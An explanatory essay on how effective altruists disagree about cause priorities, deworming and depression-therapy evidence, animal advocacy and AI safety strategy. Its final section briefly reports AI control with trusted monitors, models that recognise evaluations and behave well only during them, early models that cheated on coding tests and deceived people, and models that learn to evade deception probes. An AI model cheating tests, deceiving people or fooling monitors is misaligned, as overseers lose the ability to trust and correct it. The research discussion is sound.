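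Many supporters of AI safety deny that they are chasing remote possibilities. They think the chance of catastrophe is a few per cent or more, although each donor's share in preventing it is tiny, like one voter's share in deciding an election. This is a good answer if the work as a whole has a reasonable chance of succeeding, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks the whole field will probably make no difference.

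### Trials and guesses

Malaria prevention has been tested in many trials, but estimates of its cost-effectiveness still depend on judgement. GiveWell (2026) calls its own cost-effectiveness figures "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. For a grant for bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, it had to estimate how well the nets prevent malaria, how many children in particular areas catch the disease and die of it, and how long the nets last. New research can substantially change the estimate for even a well-studied programme. GiveWell now thinks the charity GiveDirectly's cash transfers do three to four times as much good as it previously believed.

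No trial could measure how much the AI grant changes the risk of extinction, but scaling up the "one in a million" estimate helps show whether it is plausible. If every $1 million cut the risk by that much, $1 billion would cut it by 0.1 percentage points. With an estimate of one in a hundred million, the reduction would be 0.001 percentage points. People familiar with the field could reasonably defend either estimate.

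Doubt about the size of the effect changes the order only if it is severe. If a donor thinks there is only a one in 40 chance that the figure of 8,000 lives is right, and that otherwise the grant achieves nothing, the AI grant still equals the malaria grant. Doubt about whether the work reduces risk or does harm changes the order much more easily. If the grant has a 50% chance of cutting extinction risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by as much, the expected gain is 80 lives, which is fewer than the malaria grant saves.

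A donor who compares many rough estimates and picks the highest is also likely to pick one that is too high, and the problem is worse the rougher the estimates are. Some of the worldviews in Rethink Priorities' model therefore give less weight to the most extreme simulations. One profile does this for everything above the 97.5th percentile. If 980 of 1,000 simulations gave a value of 1,000 and the other 20 gave a million, the average would be about 21,000. If the profile counted those 20 at a tenth of their value, the average would drop to about 3,000. Rethink Priorities accepts that the threshold is a judgement call and that a different one would give different results.

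### How likely an AI catastrophe is

The AI grant's effect is the chance of extinction from AI multiplied by the share of that chance the grant removes. Suppose it removes one part in 100,000. Someone who puts the risk at 10% will estimate that the grant lowers it by one in a million, and someone who puts the risk at 0.1% will estimate one in a hundred million. They agree on every moral question and on the share of the risk the grant removes, but the first ranks the grant far above malaria prevention and the second ranks it below. The two would rank equally for someone who put the risk at 0.25%.

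Forecasts also affect which catastrophes people prioritize. Rethink Priorities has to divide total extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear threats, and warns that small changes in these shares can shift much of the allocation. On its *Cross-Cause Fund* page, it says it is less confident in the split between these threats than in the rest.

AI may also change the value of the other grants. A child saved from malaria gains fewer years of life if a catastrophe comes in ten years, and a campaign for hens may become pointless if technology transforms farming. At launch, the model cut the value of all work outside AI by 40%, which in the example lowers the malaria grant from 200 deaths averted to 120. Davis told a reader that he chose 40% after informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies. The current version has a separate multiplier for each fund, which can be above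 1 in case AI makes the work more effective.

The reader doubted that animal welfare should receive 46% of the money when AI was advancing so fast. But according to Rethink Priorities, even raising the discount to 90% gave AI work little more money. It also lowered the total for catastrophic risks, because the discount applied to biological and nuclear risks too. The model's cautious worldviews still didn't favor long shots when other causes looked worse. AI forecasts therefore mattered less in this model than they do for a single donor who goes by expected value.

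### AI safety for people alive today

Even counting only people alive today, the AI grant in the example beats the malaria grant if it cuts extinction risk by more than one in 40 million. A 1% chance of extinction in the next few decades amounts to 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. For members who expect dangerous AI soon, this can be reason enough to work on reducing the risk, whether or not they accept longtermism or think creating happy people is good.

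This case depends more on the forecasts than the longtermist one does. If the risk is very low, or will only arise after most people now living have died, too few lives are at stake to make up for the low risk or the delay.

It can also lead to different conclusions about AI. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might prevent some of those deaths. On the extreme assumption that it would prevent all of them, delaying it by a year would result in 60 million more deaths. If the delay cut extinction risk by half a percentage point, it would save 40 million people alive today in expectation, so someone who counts only people alive today should oppose the delay. Someone who also counts a trillion future people would estimate that the delay saves about 5 billion lives, and would support it. People who agree that AI safety should come first may therefore disagree about how much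 delay to accept.

### Objections to the model as a whole

Laing worried mainly about who had built the cross-cause model. He asked Claude, an AI model, to classify the interests of the research team listed on the website, and concluded that half had been strong advocates for animal welfare while none had a special interest in global health. He thought the team should have been more balanced because the model involved so many subjective decisions. Davis replied that these were not the main contributors, that the project's leader had started out in global health research, and that he knew of no unbiased organisation in effective altruism, including Rethink Priorities. He asked critics to point to specific inputs that were wrong. They can do so because the inputs are published, but this does not fully meet Laing's concern, since a series of defensible choices can still favour the same cause.

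The model also fits some moral theories better than others. It has to give each option a single number, which suits theories that judge acts by their consequences. Theories of duties or rights do not score options this way, and Rethink Priorities describes its versions of them as proxies for what they would recommend. One reader, whose confidence in consequentialism was far below the 60% in the published inputs, found his preferred theory missing.

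Still, Rethink Priorities draws one conclusion from the model that bears directly on why members disagree: beliefs about animals' moral weight, risk and cluelessness affect the allocation at least as much as the cost-effectiveness of the work does. It had not yet finished the detailed sensitivity analysis that would let others check this.

### Which disputes evidence could narrow

Field studies can show how long bed nets last, how many children die of malaria in a given district, what hens do when they are free to choose, and how often caged birds are injured. But nobody can directly observe how intense a hen's pain is compared with a person's, so researchers need a theory of which traits indicate intensity, and the evidence for that theory is disputed. Even a complete answer would not settle the ranking, because a donor who thinks people have rights that hens lack, or that humans owe more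 to each other, can accept every published welfare range and still put malaria first.

Evidence about AI risk will accumulate as the systems become more capable, but funders may still not learn what a single grant achieved. If no catastrophe happens, nobody will be able to tell whether a grant that cut the risk by one in a million helped prevent one. Funders can only check intermediate results, such as whether a government passed a law or a company adopted a safety technique, and then argue about how much those results reduced the risk.

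Rankings depend on values even where the data are best. GiveWell has to decide how much extra income for a poor family is as valuable as averting a death, and it can't learn that from a trial. Nor can donors use trials to decide how much risk to accept or whether future people count. Two donors might agree that the AI grant cuts extinction risk by one in a hundred million and that a trillion people will live if humanity survives. If one of them counts only people alive today, that donor would still choose malaria, while a donor who also counts future people would choose AI.

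## How do they disagree about what works in global health and animal welfare?

Effective altruists who give to the same cause still disagree about which programmes work, and some think a colleague's favourite programme achieves almost nothing. Two of the longest-running arguments in global health are about deworming pills and group therapy for depression, and in both, people who had read the same studies reached very different estimates. Animal advocates have fewer trials, so they argue more about strategy.

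### Deworming

Deworming pills are so cheap that charities and governments give them to every child in a school without testing who has worms. Giving What We Can's *Evidence Action* reports a cost of about $0.50 per child. Nobody disputes that the pills kill worms, but people disagree about whether the children who take them grow up healthier, better educated or richer.

Most of the evidence that deworming has lasting benefits comes from one experiment. From 1998, the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied 75 Kenyan schools that introduced deworming at different times over three years. In 2004 they reported that deworming had raised school attendance, even among untreated pupils nearby. Follow-up studies found that after about ten years, men from the schools that started early worked 3.5 hours a week more than men from the other schools, who averaged about 20. After twenty years,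 people who had received two to three extra years of deworming spent 14% more and earned 13% more per hour.

In 2015, two teams re-analysed the original data. Aiken and colleagues corrected errors in the calculations, and much of the reported benefit to neighbouring schools disappeared. Davey and colleagues found that the evidence for better attendance depended on how they combined the years of data. At the same time, an updated review from Cochrane, which summarises medical trials, found little or no average benefit from mass deworming for children's growth or school performance. Kremer and Miguel replied that their results held up when they gave every pupil equal weight. GiveWell welcomed the re-analyses but thought an aggressive media push had led people to exaggerate them.

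The earnings results come from separate surveys, so errors in the attendance data do not refute them. But they are harder to believe if deworming barely improved health or schooling, because it is then unclear how it could have raised incomes. The earnings effect that GiveWell uses is also statistically weak. Its p-value is about 0.3, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least this large about 30% of the time. The result for consumption is stronger, with a p-value of 0.058.

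GiveWell therefore discounts the result heavily. It multiplies the income gain of about 10.9% by 0.13, which leaves 1.4%. It chose that multiplier by weighing the trial against its own expectation, based on deworming's effects on health and other possible mechanisms, that incomes would rise by only about 1%. It then discounts the gain again because the Kenyan children had unusually many worms, partly due to flooding linked to El Niño. In 2017, GiveWell put this second discount at roughly a factor of ten for typical programmes, which would reduce the 1.4% to about 0.14%.

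Even a gain that small can justify the cost. For a hypothetical person who earns $1,000 a year, 0.14% is $1.40 a year. Three years of pills cost about $1.50, so the extra earnings would cover them in a little over a year, and the gain might last for decades. A donor who goes by expected value can therefore fund deworming even if she thinks it probably does nothing for incomes.

The same 2017 review found GiveWell's discounts reasonable but said ideally nobody would have to judge a cause on one study. Charities and governments were spending tens of millions of dollars a year on deworming, and better research would have cost a small fraction of that.

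Other effective altruists have challenged the rest of the calculation. The Happier Lives Institute, which ranks charities by how much they improve people's own ratings of their lives, questioned in *Deworming and decay* how GiveWell modelled the gains over time. Taken at face value, the surveys show the earnings gain shrinking from about 26% to 7% and then 4%. Cohen, in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, credited the criticism and added an adjustment for it. According to Kaplan, who also worked at GiveWell, the adjustment changed GiveWell's overall view of deworming by only around 10%. The estimates already varied far more between places, from 38 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, in Kenya, to a negative figure, on one island of Zanzibar.

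SoGive raised another problem in *Economic losers*: if dewormed children get better jobs partly by beating other applicants, some of their gain is someone else's loss. A trial comparing treated and untreated people cannot easily detect this, because losses among the untreated make the treatment look better. After about 200 hours of research, SoGive put deworming at 6 to 10 times the value of cash, compared with GiveWell's 12 to 19 times.

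In 2022 GiveWell removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reports that GiveWell wanted top charities to have a high likelihood of significant impact, and was less certain about deworming than about the charities it kept. It continued to support deworming through another fund, so the change mainly affected which donors it thought should bear the risk. In *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* (2024), GiveWell still estimated that a dollar spent on deworming in Nigeria did 11 to 15 times as much good as a dollar given as cash. GiveWell has since decided to continue its support in Nigeria and end it gradually in Kenya and Pakistan. Worms have become much less common in Kenya, so each pill does less good there.

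New grants have not settled the question. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2026) reviews about $10 million spent to help Indian states deworm more children. GiveWell concedes that the effect is hard to measure because it did not pay for surveys before the work began.

### Therapy for depression

StrongMinds treats depression, mainly in Uganda and Zambia, by training people without clinical degrees to lead group therapy. The Happier Lives Institute (2021) estimated that StrongMinds was 12 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, with a 95% interval from 4 to 24. The institute measures benefits in WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10.

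In March 2023, GiveWell published its own calculation alongside the institute's. Both started with the same improvement in depression, 0.8 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people), but their results differed by more than a factor of four.

| Step | Happier Lives Institute | GiveWell |
|---|---|---|
| Initial effect, in standard deviations | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extra discounts for bias and larger scale | none | × 0.51 |
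| Multiplier for duration | × 2.1 | × 1.7 |
| Multiplier for the rest of the household | × 3.6 | × 1.6 |
| Life satisfaction points per standard deviation | × 2.17 | × 1.56 |
| WELLBYs per person treated | 13.2 | 1.8 |
| Cost per person treated | $170 | $105 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 |

The household multiplier made the biggest difference. The institute assumed that each other member of the household gained 53% as much as the person in therapy, while GiveWell guessed 15%. The institute based its figure on three small studies. Two of these involved mothers or other caregivers of seriously ill children, who might benefit more than usual. A critic noticed that in the third, the parents' depression had got worse, and the institute conceded that correcting for this lowered its figure to 38%.

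GiveWell's extra discounts, which it called subjective, nearly halved the effect again. GiveWell worried that patients tell interviewers what they want to hear, that journals prefer to publish positive results, and that a programme works less well as it grows. It also doubted that four to eight weeks of therapy would help for much more than a year. Its best guess was that StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective as GiveWell's marginal grants, with a plausible range from 5% to 80%.

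StrongMinds' data partly support the worry about patients' self-reports. According to StrongMinds' *2026 Q2 Report* (2026), clients placed themselves at 3.1 on a ten-point ladder of life quality before therapy and at 7.5 a year afterwards. The Ugandan average is 3.5. It is hard to believe that a short course of group therapy left depressed people more than twice as satisfied with their lives as the average Ugandan. The figures also have no control group.

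Comparing therapy with bed nets requires a view about how bad death is. The institute multiplied the years gained by the gap between average life satisfaction and the "neutral point", at which life is no better than death. With an average of 4.95, a neutral point of 0.5 and 50 more years of life, saving someone is worth about 222 WELLBYs. At $3,000 per life, that is 74 WELLBYs per $1,000, before small additions for grief and income. If the neutral point were 2, it would be 49. In its later report, *Talking through depression*, the institute estimated 56 WELLBYs per $1,000 for bed nets if death is bad in proportion to the wellbeing it prevents. It estimated 29 on a view that gives less weight to the deaths of very young children because they have weaker psychological ties to their future selves.

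GiveWell also objected that the institute's numbers implied that treating about 20 people for depression does more good than saving a child's life. On GiveWell's numbers, it would take treating 137 people. The objection is fairly weak, since one reason to measure wellbeing is to correct intuitions about what improves it, and GiveWell itself was unsure how much weight to give the objection.

Soon after GiveWell's report, McGuire, one of the institute's researchers, still defended a high estimate of 10.5 WELLBYs per treatment. That November the institute cut its estimate for StrongMinds from 62 WELLBYs per $1,000 to 30, then raised it to 40 a year later. By then it had reviewed 84 trials of psychotherapy in poorer countries. The Happier Lives Institute (2025) now assumes that other members of the household gain 16% as much as the patient. It puts the total effect at 1.80 WELLBYs per person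 treated, almost exactly GiveWell's best guess in 2023. The remaining gap between the institute's 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 and GiveWell's 17 comes from the cost per person, which the institute puts at $45 and GiveWell put at $105.

StrongMinds reports that its cost per person has kept falling, from $40 in 2023 to $23 in 2024, $15 in 2025 and $10.55 in the first half of 2026. In its 2023 report, GiveWell valued its marginal grants for bed nets at 70 WELLBYs per $1,000. If each treatment is worth 1.8 WELLBYs, therapy does more good per dollar than the nets once it costs less than about $26 per person. At $10.55, it would produce about 170 WELLBYs per $1,000, more than twice as many as the nets.

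This calculation assumes that a $10 treatment helps as much as a $45 one. StrongMinds has cut costs largely by handing delivery to governments, teachers and community health workers, who may run the groups less well. Its cost figure also leaves out some of what others pay. StrongMinds' *2025 Q4 report* (2026) found that the governments of Uganda and Zambia each covered about 9% of programme costs. The Happier Lives Institute has been slow to adopt the lower figures. Its *Charity evaluations* still gives an estimate of 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, based on 2023 costs, although the institute said in December 2025 that a cost of $20 would raise the estimate to 90.

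The one published randomised trial of StrongMinds' model against a control group had disappointing results. In *Therapy, Mental Health, and Human Capital Accumulation among Adolescents in Uganda*, Baird, Ozler and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 106 girls' clubs to therapy, therapy followed by a cash payment, or neither. A year after therapy, the share of girls with minimal depression was about five percentage points higher than the control group's 18 to 28%. After two years, the difference had disappeared. Girls who also received cash did worse than those who had therapy alone, possibly because the pandemic forced them to spend the money on their families' basic needs.

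Happier Lives Institute's *Baird et al. and StrongMinds FAQ* gives the Baird et al. trial only about a fifth of the weight in its estimate. In the trial, StrongMinds was working through a partner for the first time, the group leaders were young and inexperienced, and 44% of the girls attended no sessions, compared with 4% of clients in the ordinary programme. These are good reasons to expect better results from StrongMinds now, but working through partners is also how it has become so cheap.

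Based on the trial alone, the institute estimates that therapy produces about 7 WELLBYs per $1,000, slightly less than cash transfers. At therapy's usual cost, this implies about 0.3 WELLBYs per person. At $10.55 per person, the same effect would produce about 29 WELLBYs per $1,000, nearly four times as much as cash but less than half as much as bed nets. Whether therapy now beats nets depends on whether its true effect is closer to 1.8 WELLBYs per person or to 0.3.

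A better trial could answer that. An earlier forum critique, *StrongMinds should not be a top rated charity yet*, objected that the charity had promised more follow-up data but published none after its first two groups of patients. StrongMinds' *2025 Q2 report* (2025) describes a pilot for a randomised trial of its six-week programme planned for 2026, and in December 2025 the charity was still raising money for it. The institute has said it would seriously reconsider its recommendation if the new trial also found very small effects.

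### Strategies for helping animals

Some animal advocates try to persuade people to eat fewer animal products, but effective altruists have tended to favour corporate campaigns, such as those against eggs from caged hens, because one company's promise can affect millions of birds and outsiders can check whether the company keeps it. *Maybe family planning charities are better for farmed animals*, a forum post, cites an estimate that the Humane League, which mainly runs such campaigns, saves about four animals per dollar. But the estimate counts improving several animals' lives as "saving" one if the improvements add up to enough, so it depends on how much better life is outside a cage.

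Diet change would do more for each animal if it worked, since hens that are never bred cannot suffer. It is hard to tell whether it works, because researchers often have to rely on what people say they eat. It can also backfire, because a cow yields over a hundred times as much meat as a chicken, so someone who replaces beef with chicken causes farmers to raise many more animals. Supporters of diet change reply that companies can break their promises, and that stronger laws will need a public that cares about animals.

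Advocates also disagree about which animals to help. Hens' problems are well documented, and it is relatively easy to accept that they suffer. Farmed fish and shrimps are far more numerous, and far fewer people work on them. One forum member estimated that a project to make shrimp slaughter more humane was over 40,000 times as cost-effective as leading global health charities, assuming that Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges are roughly right. If a shrimp's welfare mattered a thousand times less, the project would still be about 40 times as cost-effective. Someone who doubts that shrimps feel anything could reasonably call this another case of a tiny probability determining the conclusion, while someone who thinks they probably do would see a neglected opportunity.

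The whole animal movement is divided by an older argument about whether to reform farming at all. Abolitionists such as the legal scholar Gary Francione think that people should stop using animals altogether, and that better cages make customers comfortable with buying eggs. Reformers reply that hens alive now can't wait for abolition and that successful campaigns build support for further ones. If egg farming would otherwise end in 40 years, a reform that removes a quarter of the hens' suffering reduces the total unless it delays abolition by more than about 13 years. No trial can measure such a delay, so both sides rely on the history of other social movements and on guesses about how consumers and companies will react.

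The philosopher Alice Crary objects to how effective altruists rank animal groups. In *Against "Effective Altruism"* (2021), she criticises Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities much as GiveWell recommends global health ones. She argues that its methods favour factory-farm reforms whose results are easy to count. She says donors follow the ratings, which leaves groups whose work is harder to measure short of money, including those that organise local communities or oppose the economic system behind factory farming.

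Defenders can reply that any donor with limited money has to leave some groups out, so a group's loss of funding is a problem only if that group would have used the money better. They can add that much of the money for farm animals comes from funders whom effective altruism brought into the field, and that most of it would never have gone to the groups Crary has in mind. The second reply is convincing about new donors, but not about people who used to support a local group and switched because of a rating. Neither reply addresses the possibility that groups change their work to score well. Both sides would have a stronger case with figures on how much money moved.

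### Does saving human lives harm animals?

Some effective altruists worry that saving people's lives or making them richer does more harm than good, because those people then eat more meat and more animals suffer. Members of the movement have discussed this since at least 2009 as "the meat-eater problem".

Estimating the harm means multiplying the extra animal products people eat by how long the animals live, how badly they suffer and how much that suffering counts. If a child saved from malaria lives 50 more years and eats two farmed chickens a year (both figures are invented), that makes 100 chickens. Each lives about six weeks, for a total of between 11 and 12 chicken-years. If these lives are so bad that each chicken-year loses as much as a chicken's full welfare range, the harm to set against the child's 50 years equals about four years of human life at a range of 0.33, the higher of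 the two figures for a hen, and about 11 days at 0.0026.

With the higher range, the harm would exceed the benefit if the survivor ate about 26 chickens a year, roughly what an average American eats. A donor who expects poor countries to become rich quickly, or who also counts farmed fish and shrimps, could therefore conclude that saving the child does more harm than good. The forum's topic page, *Meat eater problem*, mentions an estimate that an extra $1,000 a year for a fairly poor person causes between 1 and 190 days of animal suffering, but warns against taking the figure literally.

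Several of these inputs could be much lower. Some people think many farm animals have lives worth living, in which case eating them is not a harm of this kind. The effect on how much meat people eat may be small. Parents whose children survive may also have fewer children later, so each life saved would add less than one person to the population.

Even members who take animals seriously often reject the meat eater argument as a guide to giving. A commenter in *The meat eater problem*, a 2016 discussion, argued that anyone who thinks a few extra weeks of farm suffering matters compared with a $1,000 rise in income should already be giving to animal charities. In a 2024 thread, *How do you deal with the meat eater problem*, another commenter agreed that the harm a global health donation does to animals comes overwhelmingly from the money not going to animal charities. This is a good reason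 to change where one gives, but it doesn't show that the donation does more good than harm. A donor who wants to be sure of that could offset the harm. If the Humane League really saves four animals per dollar, offsetting the harm to 100 chickens adds $25 to the about $5,000 it costs to save a child.

Many people reject the argument on moral grounds. They think a child has a claim to be saved whatever she may later eat, and that it is perverse for donors in rich countries, who eat far more meat, to hold her future diet against her. The argument also applies more strongly to hospitals in rich countries, yet hardly anyone concludes that doctors there should stop treating patients.

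A forum post on family planning suggests that contraception charities may help farmed animals by preventing the births of people who would eat them, and may do so more cheaply than the Humane League. But if farms become humane within a few decades, children born now would mostly eat animals whose lives were worth living, and preventing those births would no longer be good for animals.

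## What do people working on AI safety disagree about?

Almost everyone who works on AI safety thinks advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about which catastrophe is most likely, how to prevent it and whom to trust to do so. They have even less evidence to settle these questions than people who disagree about deworming.

People working on AI safety share views that set them apart from many other AI experts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts, about ten of them safety researchers. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the safety researchers averaged 1.3 on the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while academics averaged 2.9. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap is large.

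### The main approaches

One influential method in technical alignment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters can only reward what they can judge, so researchers also look for ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. They argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, somebody has to know how to make it safe. Others assume that alignment may fail and work on "control", limiting the damage an untrustworthy AI could do, for instance by having a weaker but trusted model check its work.

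Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations. They reason that a deceptive model could give perfect answers for as long as it needed to, and that only studying those computations would expose it. Evaluators test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as hacking, and whether it behaves badly when it gets the chance. They argue that companies and governments will act only once they have measurable warning signs. Evaluations can fail, however, because a model may recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

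People in AI governance design laws, safety standards and agreements between countries, because a safety technique does no good if companies skip it to stay ahead of their rivals. Advocates try to win the political support these rules need. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, was once known for mathematical work on alignment, but in its 2024 communications strategy it named policymakers who could enact sweeping regulation as its main audience.

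Finally, some people take safety jobs at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, they reason that only a company at the frontier can try safety methods on the most advanced systems, set a standard that its competitors feel pressure to match, and warn governments when something goes wrong.

### Which camps favour what

Justen, whose employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, describes two long-standing networks, one formed around LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the other around Coefficient Giving. They disagree most visibly about Anthropic, which seven senior staff from OpenAI founded in 2021. Many people in Yudkowsky's network consider the company hypocritical for building the technology it warns about, while many in the other network hope that having a cautious company at the frontier will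 lead to a better outcome. A separate camp, AI ethics, concentrates on present harms such as biased software and the treatment of data workers, and has often complained that talk of extinction distracts from these harms.

The physicist Max Tegmark divided the AI safety community differently in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025). His Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Its members think competition makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B opposes the race because nobody may be able to control the result. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines. He invited the heads of the leading US AI companies to sign a 2025 statement against building superintelligence.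 None did, although several had signed a 2023 statement that AI might cause human extinction.

Several readers said that neither camp described them. One wanted global coordination, but also safety work in case coordination fails, and thought a relatively responsible company shouldn't stop on its own. These views are consistent, because a company that stops alone may only let a less careful rival take the lead. A reader from OpenAI objected that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence and that a ban would drive development into secrecy. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, written in reply, called the two-camp framing counterproductive.

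The person who reposted *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the EA Forum had largely stopped identifying with effective altruism because they believed that most of the movement's money, power and influence was in Camp A. Nobody has measured Camp A's share directly, but several surveys provide indirect evidence.

### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field. In February 2026, the organisers surveyed people who were going to attend, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the report on the results. The human co-authors checked every claim by hand and found no errors.

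The median respondent saw a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people put the chance at 70% or more. Some of this spread comes from the wording, since two people could expect the same future and give very different numbers. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they are today no longer existed.

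Respondents also rated whether the community should put more or less effort into various problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or small group uses AI to seize lasting power, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on it. Misaligned AI averaged −0.14. People who expected AI to be able to do over 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less.

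The question was about extra resources, so the averages don't show that respondents thought human takeover was the greater danger. Suppose misaligned AI poses a 15% risk and 1,000 people work on it, while human takeover poses a 5% risk and 50 people work on it (the numbers are invented). Ten more people would increase the effort on misalignment by 1% and the effort on human takeover by 20%. If a given percentage increase in effort removes the same share of either risk, those ten people would do nearly seven times as much good working on human takeover as on misalignment.

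Respondents could also choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between the United States and China ranked highest. A respondent could consider technical research essential and still think it had enough support compared with the other fields.

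Commenters objected that the summit's guest list left out whole camps. One estimated that the guests represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety, and complained that the organisers had recommended essays promoting work on human takeover before polling the guests about it. An organiser replied that many guests had probably answered the poll before reading the essays. A second commenter named five groups that fit poorly into the circles the summit drew on: MIRI, the Pause AI movement, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how AI systems and societies interact, and Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

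The first commenter also suspected that people had read the question about resources differently, some asking for more of everything and others assuming a fixed total. That difference would make an average as close to zero as −0.14 almost meaningless. The preference for more work on human takeover is much stronger, though the reading list may have contributed to it. The survey probably also understates disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive, because people who think it is a century away have little reason to become leaders in AI safety.

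### Polls of researchers and forum readers

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, ran polls in 2026. A panel of 14 researchers answered 14 questions privately. Readers of the EA Forum and related sites then cast 1,444 votes on 15 questions, or about 96 per question. Both groups used a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree).

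Among the public voters, 84% agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide from interpretability tools, but the panel was divided and averaged only +0.4. The panel leaned towards the view that extra work on s-risks from AI (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than extra work on existential risk (+1.2), while the public leaned against it (−1.2).

Howie Lempel, a forum reader, pointed out that about five of the 14 panellists mainly studied animal welfare or digital minds and that at least two others focused on suffering. That is about half the panel, and few people would say that half of alignment researchers do such work. CaML accepted the criticism, so the panel's answer on s-risks is weak evidence of what the field thinks.

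Public voters were most divided over whether AI safety neglects non-human suffering. CaML noticed that some who agreed compared the attention animals get with how much suffering is at stake, while some who disagreed compared it with what most people think animals deserve. Both groups could be right, because they used different standards. When CaML published the questions, Vasco Grilo complained that his answers could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on the definitions.

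An older pair of surveys covered more researchers. In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that the researchers found evaluations and interpretability most promising and theoretical work least promising. They didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment before human-level AI arrived. More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. That counts against the idea that everyone close to effective altruism wants to race to build AI, although researchers' views may differ from those of funders.

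AE Studio suspected that researchers liked evaluations and interpretability because these fields offer quick, measurable and prestigious results. AE Studio had its own interest in neglected approaches, but the suspicion is reasonable. Most researchers also did not expect human-level AI within five years but wrongly thought their colleagues did.

A reader who had started the alignment survey and given up guessed that the respondents were mostly junior. AE Studio replied that about 80% had funding for their work and 75% had done it for over a year. A stronger objection concerned the survey of effective altruists, which seemed to show that they found AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. A critic of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* cited much larger samples that put AI risk well ahead of animal welfare.

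### How hard alignment is

Much of the disagreement about approaches is about whether success with today's models is evidence about much more powerful ones. In a 2022 post, Nate Soares of MIRI argued that it is not. He expects an AI's abilities to suddenly start working across many new areas while its good behaviour fails to carry over, so the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Someone who believes this will see little value in making current models more polite and will want governments to stop development before that happens.

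Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he acknowledged that early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks, had cheated on coding tests and deceived people. He still thought the problem looked increasingly solvable. Some summit attendees agreed that developers had greatly reduced such behaviour, while others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be deadly in a more capable system.

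His Anthropic colleague Evan Hubinger stands somewhere between Leike and Soares. He wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He would expect to succeed if the whole task were to train away easily detected bad behaviour, but he thinks the difficult parts are still to come. A commenter replied that the models already provide evidence about those parts, because they are intelligent without pursuing goals ruthlessly. In the commenter's view, training would have to push a model very hard to make it dangerous.

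The same commenter wanted developers to train models against probes, which are detectors that check a model's internal state for signs of behaviour such as deception. A CaML panellist thought it would be hard for models to fool interpretability tools without strong training pressure. But training against a probe is one way to apply that pressure. A model can stop setting off the detector by becoming honest or by learning to be dishonest in a way the detector misses, and the developer may not be able to tell which happened.

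In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike proposed that people align only the next generation of models, rather than a superintelligence, and then use those models to help align the generation after. He thought this could work because checking research is easier than producing it. The plan depends on how reliable each step is. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on its alignment, ten generations succeed about 90% of the time, but at 95% the figure falls to about 60%. Critics at the summit asked whether the plan differed from building a superintelligence and hoping for the best. It does if people can recognise a subtly flawed safety proposal, but that is what they would find hardest to check.

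### How soon powerful AI comes

Someone who expects powerful AI within three years will favour people who already have influence inside companies and methods that work on existing models. If powerful AI is 15 years away, it makes more sense to train new researchers, try theoretical ideas and build government agencies. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li asked 54 safety experts whether the field should spend its resources quickly. Of the 19 who replied, four or five thought the next one or two years were especially important, while about eight preferred to pace themselves because they thought the next five to ten years would matter as much. Respondents wanted to give AI safety anywhere from about 20% to about 100% of effective altruism's resources.

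At the 2026 summit, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI able to do more than 90% of jobs would exist by 2033, and answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

### Whether to trust companies and governments

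A safety researcher who joins a company has to believe that its leaders will act on bad news even when that means losing the lead. Someone who doubts this will look to governments, but governments can also write bad rules or want powerful AI for themselves. The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), none of them from MIRI, named mistakes that reflect distrust of both companies and governments. These mistakes included supporting the leading AI companies and so encouraging a race, ignoring policy for too long, and campaigning for an unhelpful pause.

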